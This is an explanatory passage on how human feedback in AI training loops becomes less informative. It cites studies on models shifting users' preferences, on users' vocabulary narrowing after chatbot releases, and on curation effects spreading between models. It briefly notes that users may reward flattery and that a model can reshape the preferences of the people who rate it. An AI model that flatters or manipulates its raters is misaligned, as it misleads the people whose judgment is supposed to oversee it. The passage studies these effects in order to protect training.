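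Developers could also get feedback from the real consequences of a model's advice, which would cost less than surveys. An assistant that advises people to push into a queue will get complaints, and its developer can train on them. Users' reactions are better evidence of human approval than another agent's rating, but they are imperfect. People may reward flattery, and those harmed by bad advice, such as the others in the queue, often aren't the ones giving feedback.

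Feedback also becomes less informative if the model changes the preferences of the people who give it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs and gradually come to like what they see. If the model trains only on the chosen outputs, the loop can settle on any single output, and the starting point affects which one. Users and model would then agree completely, but their agreement would be little evidence of what users wanted at the start.

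Some evidence suggests that such a loop exists. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined real conversations with chatbots and found that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out, and stayed lower. Changes in who used the chatbots, or what they used them for, might also explain this. In the queue example, if half of the ten human statements in each round repeated the model's current opinions and went through the same revision, the minority view would settle at 2.1% instead of 3.6%.

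Feedback from one group of users can also worsen a model that serves another group. In the image experiments of *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), people's choices moved one model towards warm colours. Its images then entered the training data of a second model, which also began to produce warm colours, although these images scored low on its own users' preferences. Stronger curation improved the first model but made the second worse. Models from two companies whose users disagree about norms could affect each other in the same way through generated text on the web.

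Human feedback therefore protects a training loop best when it comes from outside the loop. Developers could survey a representative sample of people, not only their own users, and record each person's judgment before showing them any model's answer.
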